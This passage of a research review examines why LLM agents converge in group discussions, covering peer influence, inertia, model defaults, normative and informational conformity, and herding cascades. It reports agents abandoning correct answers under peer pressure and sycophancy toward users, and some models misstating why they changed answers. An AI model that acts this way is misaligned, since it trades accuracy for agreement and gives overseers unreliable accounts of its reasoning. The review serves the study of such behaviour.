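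Peers may therefore matter more when the model has no strong preference. On tax benefits and cash support, nearly every agent ended on the same side with or without peers, which left little room for peers to change the outcome. The study is good evidence that agents can end up unanimous without influencing each other, but weaker evidence that they ignore each other, because influence was hard to detect on most of its questions.

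### Why a reminder holds agents in place

Without hearing anyone else, the GPT-6-sol agents drifted towards one side only when they wrote out their views as well as retaking the survey. When they retook it without speaking, 16 per cent of their answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Unstable survey answers alone therefore don't explain why half the agents change sides.

A likely explanation is that the agents had no record of which side they had started on, because the speaking prompt didn't include their answers to the first survey. Each agent wrote what the model was most likely to produce for its persona, and its answer in the next survey then followed what it had written. When that answer differed from the first, the agent appeared to have changed its mind.

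Jang and colleagues tested this by adding one line to each agent's first speaking prompt, telling it which side it supported. The last column of the table shows the results when they kept this reminder but hid each agent's own messages from it during the survey.

| Model | Changed sides, no reminder | With reminder | With reminder, own messages hidden in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
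| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The reminder worked mainly through the agents' own messages. An agent reminded of its side argued for it, reread its argument before the survey and stayed on that side. In a further test with GPT-6-sol, agents wrote an opening statement for a side the researchers had assigned, and none changed sides. Hiding the messages of a peer on the same side made no difference, but when the agents could not see their own messages, 47 per cent changed sides.

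This looks like inertia, but the reminder may also have worked as an instruction. Agents kept to an assigned side almost as firmly as to one they had chosen, so they may not have been defending a view of their own. Either way, a researcher may conclude that agents are stubborn with the reminder and easily persuaded without it, but neither result is much evidence of how peers influence them.

The study also used a real case, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Support for resuming barely changed during the panel's final session, from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent of those who took a side. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of real respondents. Support among the agents ranged across models from 31 to 49 per cent after the discussion and from 28 to 49 per cent after sealed monologues, and no model's two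 figures differed by more than nine percentage points.

They also showed each of these agents the same argument against its position, varying only the stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 92.6 per cent switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own last message, 74.5 per cent when it gave no source, 33.5 per cent when it named an expert and 18.1 per cent when it named another participant. On the other policy questions, 16 per cent of answers changed without any argument, so the argument may have had almost no effect when attributed to another participant. All six models switched less often when the prompt attributed the argument to another participant than when it gave no source.

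### Where a model's opinions settle

Agents that move to the same position independently must share a default, a position their model tends towards regardless of who argues for it. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested whether such defaults or the agents' starting opinions better explain a group's final position. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds, on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Another model scored each message on a scale from against to for.

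The researchers compared the results with the DeGroot model, a classic model of opinion formation in which everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions. If x_k(t) is agent k's opinion in round t and a_jk is the weight it gives to agent j, then

x_k(t) = sum over j of a_jk · x_j(t − 1)

In a connected network, all opinions approach the same value,

final opinion = sum over j of π_j · x_j(0)

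where π_j measures how central agent j is. The outcome is always a weighted average of the starting opinions. Three equally central agents that start at 0, 0.5 and 1 should end at 0.5.

The agents converged, but the formula predicted the correct final category (for, neutral or against) in 32 per cent of cases, about as often as random guessing. In bitcoin discussions, groups that started mostly in favour could still end up against, while groups that started mostly against tended to stay there. In veganism discussions, the tendency was towards being in favour.

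However, the formula predicted the speed of agreement quite well. According to the theory, disagreement halves after

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number that is closer to 1 when opinions spread slowly through the network. If it is 0.5, disagreement halves every round, and if it is 0.9, this takes about 6.6 rounds. The measured times were close to these predictions. If the agents had been drifting towards the default separately, the connections between them should not have affected the speed, so they probably did influence each other. Their influence seems to have determined how fast they agreed, while the model's default largely determined what they agreed on.

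The default can also depend on the question's wording. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks have been replaced. The agents ran on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B and held opinions on a seven-point scale. In each interaction, one agent argued for its opinion, and another could move one point towards that opinion, move one point away or keep its own opinion unchanged.

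The groups came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship is the same or that the ship is not the same. A tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given can explain both results, but a fixed view about the ship can't.

The preprint called this tendency sycophancy. In the published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue that the agents accept arguments for the statement more readily than arguments against it, so many small, uneven shifts in opinion move the whole group towards agreement. In the preprint, this description fits the Mistral agents well, but the Llama agents accepted most opinions, whichever direction they came from.

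### A default that looks like a compromise

*Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) comes closer to compromise proposals. Groups of 18 agents decided whether an item should get full, partial or no funding. Over 90 rounds, two agents at a time read each other's opinions and stated new ones in their own words. The table shows the average share of agents holding each opinion at the end, when a third had started with each. "None" includes agents that refused to name an amount.

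| Item | Llama 3, partial | Llama 3, none | Mistral, partial | Mistral, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thing A" | 96.9% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 90.8% |
| Affordable housing | 97.2% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 30.0% |
| Destructive bombs | 66.1% | 32.8% | 10.3% | 88.9% |

The same starting opinions led to nearly opposite results in the two models. Changing only the item's name shifted many Mistral agents from no funding to partial funding. When half the Llama 3 agents started in favour of full funding for "Thing A" and the other half in favour of none, 81.7 per cent ended up in favour of partial funding, which no agent had proposed at the start. They often justified this as balanced or fair. The agents may have reached a compromise, but partial funding may also be the answer Llama 3 tends to give when its prompt mentions two competing items.

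When all the Llama 3 agents started by supporting full funding for destructive bombs, only 5.6 per cent still did at the end. The first agents to abandon that position had read only opinions that agreed with it. Cisneros-Velarde attributes such changes to the models' safety training.

The answer format also mattered. When agents had to choose one of the three options instead of writing freely, all 20 runs ended in consensus on partial funding in 83 per cent of setups for Llama 3 and 97 per cent for Mistral, excluding setups that began in consensus. These agents did not shift towards no funding when the topic was bombs. In the free-text version, agents changed their opinions less when they could see their own previous ones. When 16 of 18 Llama 3 agents started in favour of full funding for "Thing A", 28.1 per cent still favoured it at the end, compared with 6.7 per cent when they could not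 see their previous opinions.

None of the three sets of opinion experiments had agents reconsider their opinions alone, so they don't measure how much of the change in opinion required discussion. They do show that agents ending up with the same opinion, even a moderate one, is poor evidence that they persuaded each other.

### A no-peer control for compromise proposals

A sealed monologue works as a control when an agent is choosing between two policies, because the agent can answer without knowing what the others want. Proposing a compromise requires that knowledge, as Leila's proposal on Noah's behalf did, so the control has to include what the others want but not a finished plan.

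For the Saturday plan, an experiment could include the steps between the hiking agent's 30 per cent on its own and its 80 per cent after reading the museum agent's message. The percentages below are also invented.

| What the hiking agent reads | Proposes the museum and the river |
|---|---|
| Only the task and its own persona | 30% |
| Also a list of what the other two want | 60% |
| The list and the museum agent's plan, without reasons | 75% |
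| The list, the plan and the museum agent's reasons | 80% |
| The list and a different plan that suits everyone equally well | 25% |

With these numbers, 30 of the 50 percentage points would come from knowing what the others want, 15 from seeing the plan and 5 from the reasons. Only the 20 points from the plan and the reasons would count as conformity to the museum agent's proposal. In the final row, which is a test of whether the agent would follow any acceptable plan it saw, the share drops from 60 to 25 per cent. This would suggest that the agent does follow any acceptable plan, and that the museum agent's plan has no special merit.

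The list has to come from the personas, because a summary of the discussion could reveal the plan. All versions should use the same request, since a word like "reconsider" can change answers by itself. The experimenter has to compare the content of the plans, not just their wording. In later rounds, each agent should keep its own earlier messages, as in the sealed monologues, so that inertia is present with and without peers.

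The same list gives a baseline for consensus. If three agents each read it and plan alone, each with a 0.6 probability of picking the museum and the river, all three will pick both in about 22 per cent of rooms (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An experimenter would add the rooms in which all three agree on some other plan and compare the total with the rate of consensus in real discussions.

The experiment can detect copying only if the task has several good compromises. In the leaving-present example, 40 euros was the only amount within everyone's limits, so three capable agents given those limits would all propose it whether or not they had seen another agent do so.

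## Why an agent gives way to earlier speakers

A no-peer control can show that other agents' messages changed an agent's answer, but not why. The other agents may have seemed well informed, or the prompt may have described a situation in which people usually go along with a group. An option can also become more likely simply because another agent mentioned it.

### Knowing better and fitting in

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational conformity (agreeing with others because they may know better) from normative conformity (agreeing to avoid conflict or to be accepted). Informational conformity can change a person's private beliefs, and normative conformity is more likely when others can see the person's choice. There is no good evidence that language models want to be accepted, so for agents the distinction has to rest on behaviour. An agent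 shows normative conformity if it agrees more often when its prompt makes the social consequences of disagreeing worse.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that everyone it had asked preferred the other. The researchers ran each version 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them. For each statement tested, the table shows how many models voted with the others more often when the prompt contained it.

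| Statement in the prompt | Kind of influence | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will see your name and vote | Normative | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in your performance review | Normative | 5 of 6 |
| You will keep working with these people | Normative | 4 of 6 |
| The others have seen the room's walls and lighting | Informational | 5 of 6 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 reacted to all four statements, and Llama 3.1 8B reacted to none. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with the others every time when the ballot was named, so a continuing relationship could not make it do so more often.

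The named and secret ballots differ by a single sentence, so that sentence very probably caused the difference in results. It's less clear that the sentence worked by prompting anything like a wish for approval. Stories and psychology textbooks often describe people who go along with their colleagues in a public vote, and a model may be continuing that pattern. The models also hadn't chosen their preferences, so switching fruit didn't mean giving up a judgment of their own. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 ran at temperature 0, so their 120 runs are closer to one vote repeated many times than to 120 separate votes.

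In a test closer to a turn-taking discussion, the prompt included a record of two earlier meetings. An agent called agent_57 had spoken first in both, several others had agreed, and its proposal had won. Four of the six models then followed agent_57's new opinion more often than that of an agent with no such record. If other agents have already echoed the museum agent, its next proposal may therefore be more likely to win agreement. But past agreement could suggest either that agent_57 is usually right or that the group expects its members to follow it, so the result fits both kinds of conformity.

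Work on newer models suggests that informational conformity is stronger than normative conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* reports that every frontier model it tested conformed, and that they conformed more in the informational setting than in the normative one.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. A model processes text in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this state just before the model wrote its first word, once with a statement in the prompt and once without it, and subtracted:

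Δh = h(with the statement) − h(without it)

They did this separately for the named ballot and the information about the room. Up to about layer 25, the cosine similarity of the two differences was below 0, so the two statements pushed the internal state in different directions. The similarity rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

This is weak evidence for two mechanisms of conformity. One statement is about ballots and the other is about walls and lighting, so they would probably have different effects even in a prompt with no one to conform to. The researchers didn't add either difference to the model's internal state to see whether its vote changed, so both may be unrelated to the vote.

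In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) intervened on the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model 400 humanities questions that it could answer alone, together with messages from three peers who all argued for the same wrong answer. They then copied the internal state from a run without peers into the run with peers, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, presumably because later layers still drew information from the peers' messages. Copying it at layer 18 or later restored almost 97 per cent of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The messages therefore altered the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the peers' arguments from that of social pressure, because the messages contained both.

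### How many others agree

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a conformity benchmark from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted agents answered first and the tested model answered last. In one condition, all six gave the same wrong answer to a single question. In another, they answered several questions correctly before giving a wrong answer. The table shows how often the largest model tested in each of five series got a question wrong that it had answered correctly alone.

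| Model | Wrong peers | Wrong peers with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |

Four of the five models made more mistakes when the peers had a good record, which fits informational conformity. But the rates count every new mistake, including wrong answers that no peer gave and changes that would have happened if the model had answered a second time alone.

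Weng and colleagues report even higher conformity rates in a third condition, where the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds but were right in the last. A model that gives a wrong answer there is disagreeing with what its peers just said, so the condition measures distrust. Their main figures for majority size also come from this condition. With Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three, but that drop is weak evidence that more peers cause more conformity.

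One model, Qwen2 72B, showed the opposite effect. Its error rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent when one of the six peers gave the right answer. The dissenting peer had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the model may have had reason to discount it.

*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a neutral listener in debates about five policies, such as a universal basic income. Debaters running on GPT, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5 models argued for and against the policies, and after each of three turns GPT-4o picked the most persuasive debater. Choi and colleagues varied the number of debaters on each side and whether the debaters ran on a larger or a smaller model.

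| In favour | Against | Turns won by the side in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two | One, equally capable | 63.5% and 72.1% |
| One | Two, equally capable | 39.4% and 42.2% |
| One larger model | One smaller model | 74.3% |
| One smaller model | One larger model | 39.8% |
| One larger model | Two smaller models | 66.3% |
| Two smaller models | One larger model | 42.2% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the neutral agent, GPT-4o, conforms to the majority. When the three debaters were equally capable, it sided with the majority of two in about 64 per cent of turns on average. Picking a debater at random would give 67 per cent, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o gave the majority extra weight. The evidence for an effect of model size is more convincing. When one larger model argued against two smaller ones, GPT-4o sided with the larger model in 58 to 66 per cent of turns, whereas random picks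 would favour it a third of the time. GPT-4o may have found the larger models' arguments better, or merely better written.

### When nobody disagrees

Asch's subjects gave in to the group far less when one other person gave the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but it depended on how the program delivered the messages. Chat models receive each message with a label that marks it as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. The researchers put the same messages from four peers under different labels and counted how often the model abandoned a right answer.

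| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | Labelled as the user's message | Labelled as the model's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 12.75% | 60.25% |
| Four of four | 80.25% | 97.50% |

One dissenter was enough to protect most right answers when peers' messages carried the user label, but a majority overturned most right answers when the messages looked like the model's own earlier output. The second effect resembles inertia, since the model may be continuing what appears to be its own argument. A developer who passes on peers' messages under the wrong label could therefore accidentally cause a lot of agreement.

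Announcing a consensus also makes an agent more likely to give way. Three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer changed 35.75 per cent of answers, but 81 per cent when the prompt added that all three perspectives agreed. Naming the models that had supposedly written the arguments had no further effect. Moderators' remarks and summaries often include such a statement, which might influence the next speaker more than the arguments it summarises.

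The models in these three studies are mostly from 2024 or earlier. Larger models tended to be more independent in Weng and colleagues' benchmark, but newer studies do not show independence rising steadily with capability. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 64 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Silent Dissent*, the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 per cent for a Llama model.

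### Who the others are said to be

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, kept the peers' answers fixed and changed only who had supposedly given them. They tested 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, they asked it again in a fresh prompt that showed seven peers all choosing the same wrong letter without giving reasons. The prompt stated the model's own group in one sentence and labeled each answer with the peer's group.

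Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of cases. The table shows how this rate changed with three kinds of label.

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed unlabelled peers 13.3 per cent of the time, and peers from their own group three or four percentage points more often. They followed peers from other groups less, and the drop was largest when the groups were a meaningless division into blue and green. The differences for human peers and for peers of the same family could be due to chance. When the models had to reason before answering, the rate for unlabelled peers fell to 6.7 per cent and most of the group effects disappeared. Group labels may therefore matter little in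 discussions where agents explain their answers.

A dissenter helped Llama 3.1 8B but not these models. When one of seven peers gave the right answer and belonged to the same group as the others, conformity to the model's own group barely changed, from 16.7 to 16.4 per cent. When the dissenter was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. These dissenters gave only a letter, without an argument, but that can't explain much of the difference, because in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests simply stating the right answer worked nearly as well as arguing for it.

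Speakers with other labels can influence a model more than speakers of its own kind. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models gave more weight to beliefs attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models. Unlike "human participant", an expert label suggests that the speaker knows more about the subject.

### An option that someone merely mentions

An agent can move towards an answer that nobody has endorsed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put one extra sentence before a multiple-choice question and measured how it changed the model's probabilities. They used two quantities:

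gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(named answer)

push = gap without the sentence − gap with it

The named answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the named one 0.2. The gap is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A sentence with a push of 0.8 reduces the gap to 0.3, so the model keeps its answer even though most of the gap has closed. If the gap had been 0.5, the same sentence would have changed the answer.

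The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no claim about the right answer, yet it moved agents toward B at least half as much as, and up to as much as, a sentence in which a professor of the subject said the answer was B. A large part of what looks like deference to an expert can therefore come from the mention of an option alone.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models that gave up their answers mostly switched to the one their peers had named, rather than spreading across the other options. This fits both deference and an effect of the mention itself, but not doubt alone. *Silent Dissent* measured how strongly a model still represented the premise behind its original answer. In two of four models, merely mentioning an alternative premise left the answer unchanged but weakened this representation about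 as much as giving in to the majority did.

### Training models to please

Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text. They then train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often, in a second stage, to produce answers that people prefer. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy.

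Researchers often extend this explanation to other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes agents' yielding largely to RLHF, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may cause early concessions in negotiation. Testing this explanation requires comparing the same models before and after the training.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, testing each family against unanimous wrong peers in three conditions. The base model gave up right answers at least as often as the trained one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the peers' messages were labelled as the model's own output, Qwen's base model did so in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 37.9 per cent for the trained version. Training to please is therefore not necessary for this kind of yielding, and in some cases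 the training as a whole reduced it. But a base model only continues a text, and a text in which three experts choose A usually continues with A. The trained models could be giving way for a different reason.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from the base models through each later stage of training. Every base model already responded to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in much the same order as its trained versions did. Training mostly made the models more confident in their own answers, with gaps between answers two to twenty times as large. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the claim just as much weight.

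The result was different when a user objected after the model had answered. The base models rarely changed their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. When the user named another answer, the trained models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same claim came before the question. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, which reduced it in the Tülu 3 models.

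These two situations resemble different points in a discussion. A second speaker in round one has read a claim but hasn't answered yet, and base models also give way in that situation. An agent in round two has already answered and now reads an objection. Training could well make it yield, but the objections in this study came from a user rather than another agent. GPT-4.1's strong inertia in the moral dilemmas also shows that not every trained model gives up its answer to another agent.

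Soffer and colleagues argue that pleasing users is a poor explanation for conformity to peers. Training rewards a model for satisfying the person it answers, not other agents. Pleasing users also doesn't explain why a model would follow a "green" group less than an unlabelled one, or AI assistants more than humans. A model may, however, treat everything in a user's message as the user's opinion, including peers' answers pasted into it. This could explain a general tendency to agree, but not the effects of the group labels.

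Prompting offers a less direct test of whether agents agree in order to please each other. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) told debating agents that correct answers would earn a payoff, but this did not appear to reduce the number of right answers they gave up. The instruction might have helped if the agents were agreeing to please each other, but a single instruction may be too weak to undo a trained habit.

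Training to please therefore hasn't been shown to make agents yield to other agents. The evidence suggests that it isn't the main cause when an agent hasn't answered yet. To find out whether it is a cause in later rounds, someone would have to repeat the objection test on the same base and trained models, with another agent objecting.

### The reasons agents give

Weng and colleagues asked models why they had changed their answers in 514 cases where the answer differed between the solitary and the group condition. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases (63 per cent), and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260 (3 per cent). Some of the denials may be true, because answers also change by chance. But both models were tested under the same conditions, so most of this difference probably reflects how the models describe their own behaviour. In one case, Llama 3 70B reasoned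 to the right answer but still chose a wrong one.

A reason given in the transcript caused the agent's answer only if the answer would have been different without it. Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the peers' persuasive arguments with deliberately weak, almost nonsensical ones. When the messages were labelled as coming from a user, the model gave up 75.75 per cent of its right answers after persuasive arguments and 30.25 per cent after weak ones, so the quality of the arguments clearly mattered. When the messages were labelled as a tool's output, the model gave up 98 per cent after persuasive arguments and 99.75 per cent after weak ones. Someone who read only the persuasive version might conclude that the arguments changed the model's answers in both cases.

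An experimenter can also test the reasons an agent gives for agreeing. If the budget agent defends the museum plan because admission is free, the experimenter can change the prompt so that the museum costs 15 euros. If the agent still supports the plan but gives another reason, the free admission probably wasn't why it agreed.

### Repeating a compromise or only giving up an answer

Nearly all of these experiments count how often agents change their answers to questions with fixed options. None tests whether an agent repeats an open compromise, so applying their results to the Saturday plan is an inference.

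The effect of mere mention predicts echoing most directly. Once the museum and the river are in the transcript, the hiking agent is more likely to write about them, whether or not it trusts the museum agent. This would also explain why agents repeat a plan's wording along with its content.

If agents conform for informational reasons, an agent would adopt a plan when the earlier speaker seems to know something useful, such as what everyone else can afford, but would amend it when its own information conflicts with the plan. It would repeat the plan unchanged mainly when it has nothing to add.

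Normative conformity predicts agreement, and a compromise is easy to agree to because it is presented as suiting everyone. But normative conformity doesn't predict that the agent will restate the plan, since "fine, count me in" is enough to avoid a conflict. If normative conformity causes the agreement, the agent should support the plan less often in a secret vote than in front of the group. The number of peers can't explain why the second speaker echoes the first, because only one agent has spoken by then, but it may affect the third speaker.

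An agent's tendency to give way to objections predicts that it will change its answer, but not what its new answer will be. When asked "Are you sure?", the hiking agent may drop its plan, but the question doesn't suggest a replacement. The agent might then propose its model's default plan, which could match the museum agent's without any copying. Giving way would make the hiking agent likely to repeat the museum plan only if the objection named that plan.

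An experimenter could test the mention effect by putting the museum plan in the prompt as a suggestion from last year that nobody in the group supports. If the hiking agent still proposes the museum more often than when the prompt omits the plan, neither the museum agent's authority nor the group's approval is needed to explain the increase.

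## What early agreement does to accuracy and dissent

An agent that follows earlier speakers can improve its own answer and still make the group less accurate, because later agents never learn what it would have said by itself. Economists described the same problem in people in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, by Abhijit Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, describe how sensible people who choose one after another can end up copying the first few choices.

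### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version, people choose in turn between options A and B, one of which is better. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. The first person follows her clue. The second can work out her clue from her choice. If his own clue matches hers, he makes the same choice, and if it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he follows his own.

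Suppose the first two people choose A and the third has a clue for B. Each clue for A doubles the odds that A is better, and the clue for B halves them:

odds of A = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

A is still twice as likely as B to be better, so the third person should choose A. The fourth person knows the third would have chosen A with either clue, so that choice adds no information, and the fourth person faces the same calculation as the third. From here on, everyone chooses A and ignores their own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

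A cascade starts once one option is two choices ahead. If the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains. In each pair, both clues are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9. The probability that the eventual cascade is right is therefore

(4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 80 per cent

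More than half of all cascades start with the third person, and 98 per cent have started by the time ten people have chosen. People who join later don't make the group any more accurate, but a majority vote of independent people improves with every pair of voters added, from 74 per cent accuracy with three people to 79 per cent with five and 88 per cent with eleven. A cascade of a thousand people is about as reliable as a vote of five. Each follower is still right more often than the 67 per cent of the time they would be right alone, so nobody has a selfish reason to stop following.

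Cascades are also fragile. If the third person chooses A but mentions having a clue for B, the next person with a clue for B counts two clues on each side and chooses B. One disclosed clue can have this effect even after fifty people have chosen A.

### How far the analogy holds for agents

Agents usually give reasons with their choices, which should make cascades rarer because later speakers can use a clue that an agent writes down. But an agent that adopts the previous answer may also justify it and leave out its own clue, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the debate about the mechanical key.

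Agents also speak more than once, so a group can correct an early mistake in a later round, as long as at least one agent still offers a different answer and the others don't stick to their earlier ones.

The third difference is that agents often make the same mistakes without copying each other, as Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o did. Suppose that every agent has the same clue on half of all questions. A majority vote of eleven agents would then be right 77 per cent of the time instead of 88, and a cascade 73 per cent instead of 80. Copying would lower the group's accuracy by about four percentage points rather than eight, because the group has less independent information to lose.

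*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents herd after a finite number of turns if they act in sequence and update their beliefs the way the theory assumes. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested what real agents do when they see only each other's choices. Agents with different personas chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and recommended the ones they liked. Each of 13 models did this in one run of 1,440 agents that could not see each other's choices, and in 16 runs of 720 agents each that saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In eight of those 16 runs, the program also sorted the titles by popularity.

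In the sorted runs, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among the independent agents did. This held for all 13 models, and for 12 when the titles were in random order. Runs with the same model and the same songs produced different hits. Models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally stayed closer to their independent choices than the others did.

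In a similar experiment with people, published in 2006, later choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 runs. The agents showed no such trend on average when the titles were sorted. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and decided for themselves how many songs to try. Also, no song is a correct choice, so the study measures how far agents depart from their independent taste, not how often they are wrong.

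### Replaying 100 human discussions

If a puzzle has a known solution, researchers can check whether a group has agreed on the right answer. In the Wason card task, people see four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solution is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get this wrong.

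In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to recreate the groups from 100 recorded chats about this task. Each agent received the answer one participant had given before the discussion. All agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode, and could speak or pass in each round.

Comparing the two kinds of group turned out to be difficult, because the human rate of full consensus depends heavily on how one counts it:

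| Method of counting | Human groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded selection of every member | 100 | 24.0% |
| Submitted answers only | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

On the first method of measuring consensus, which Shao had registered in advance, agents in chat mode reached consensus 62 percentage points more often than people did, and agents in reasoning mode 72 points more often. Much of that gap comes from the human participants who never posted, about a fifth of them. The method keeps the last answer each person selected, so one silent member with an old answer is enough to prevent a consensus. Agents almost always spoke, and the program made each of them give a final answer.

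In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, people reached full consensus 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for agents in chat mode and 95.6 per cent for agents in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But counting submitted answers instead gives almost the same gaps, of 34 and 44 points, so the agents very probably agreed more often than the people they replaced.

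To find out how much of this agreement came from the discussion, Shao reran the groups with the other agents' messages hidden. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

| Mode and condition | Full consensus | On the right answer | On a wrong answer | Share of consensuses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messages hidden | 31.0% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 85% |
| Chat, messages visible | 87.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
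| Reasoning, messages hidden | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning, messages visible | 100.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% | 88% |

In chat mode, letting agents read each other's messages doubled the number of groups that agreed on the right answer but increased almost sevenfold the number that agreed on a wrong one. Agreement therefore became a less reliable sign that the answer was right. In reasoning mode, most groups would have agreed without the messages, and reading them slightly reduced the number that agreed on the right answer. These figures leave out groups in which only a majority was right, so they don't give the accuracy of a majority vote.

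The reasoning agents may have known the solution, since the puzzle is famous. Shao therefore replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same. In reasoning mode, 98.7 per cent of groups still reached full consensus, but now 74.0 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer and 24.7 per cent on the right one. In chat mode, 43.3 per cent agreed on a wrong answer and 36.7 per cent on the right one.

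Conformity may not explain the 74.0 per cent. Shao hid the messages only on the original puzzle, where reasoning agents mostly agreed without reading them. On the altered puzzle, too, they may have made the same mistake independently. The altered rule is also less natural, so the task may have become harder as well as less familiar.

### What a debate adds to a vote

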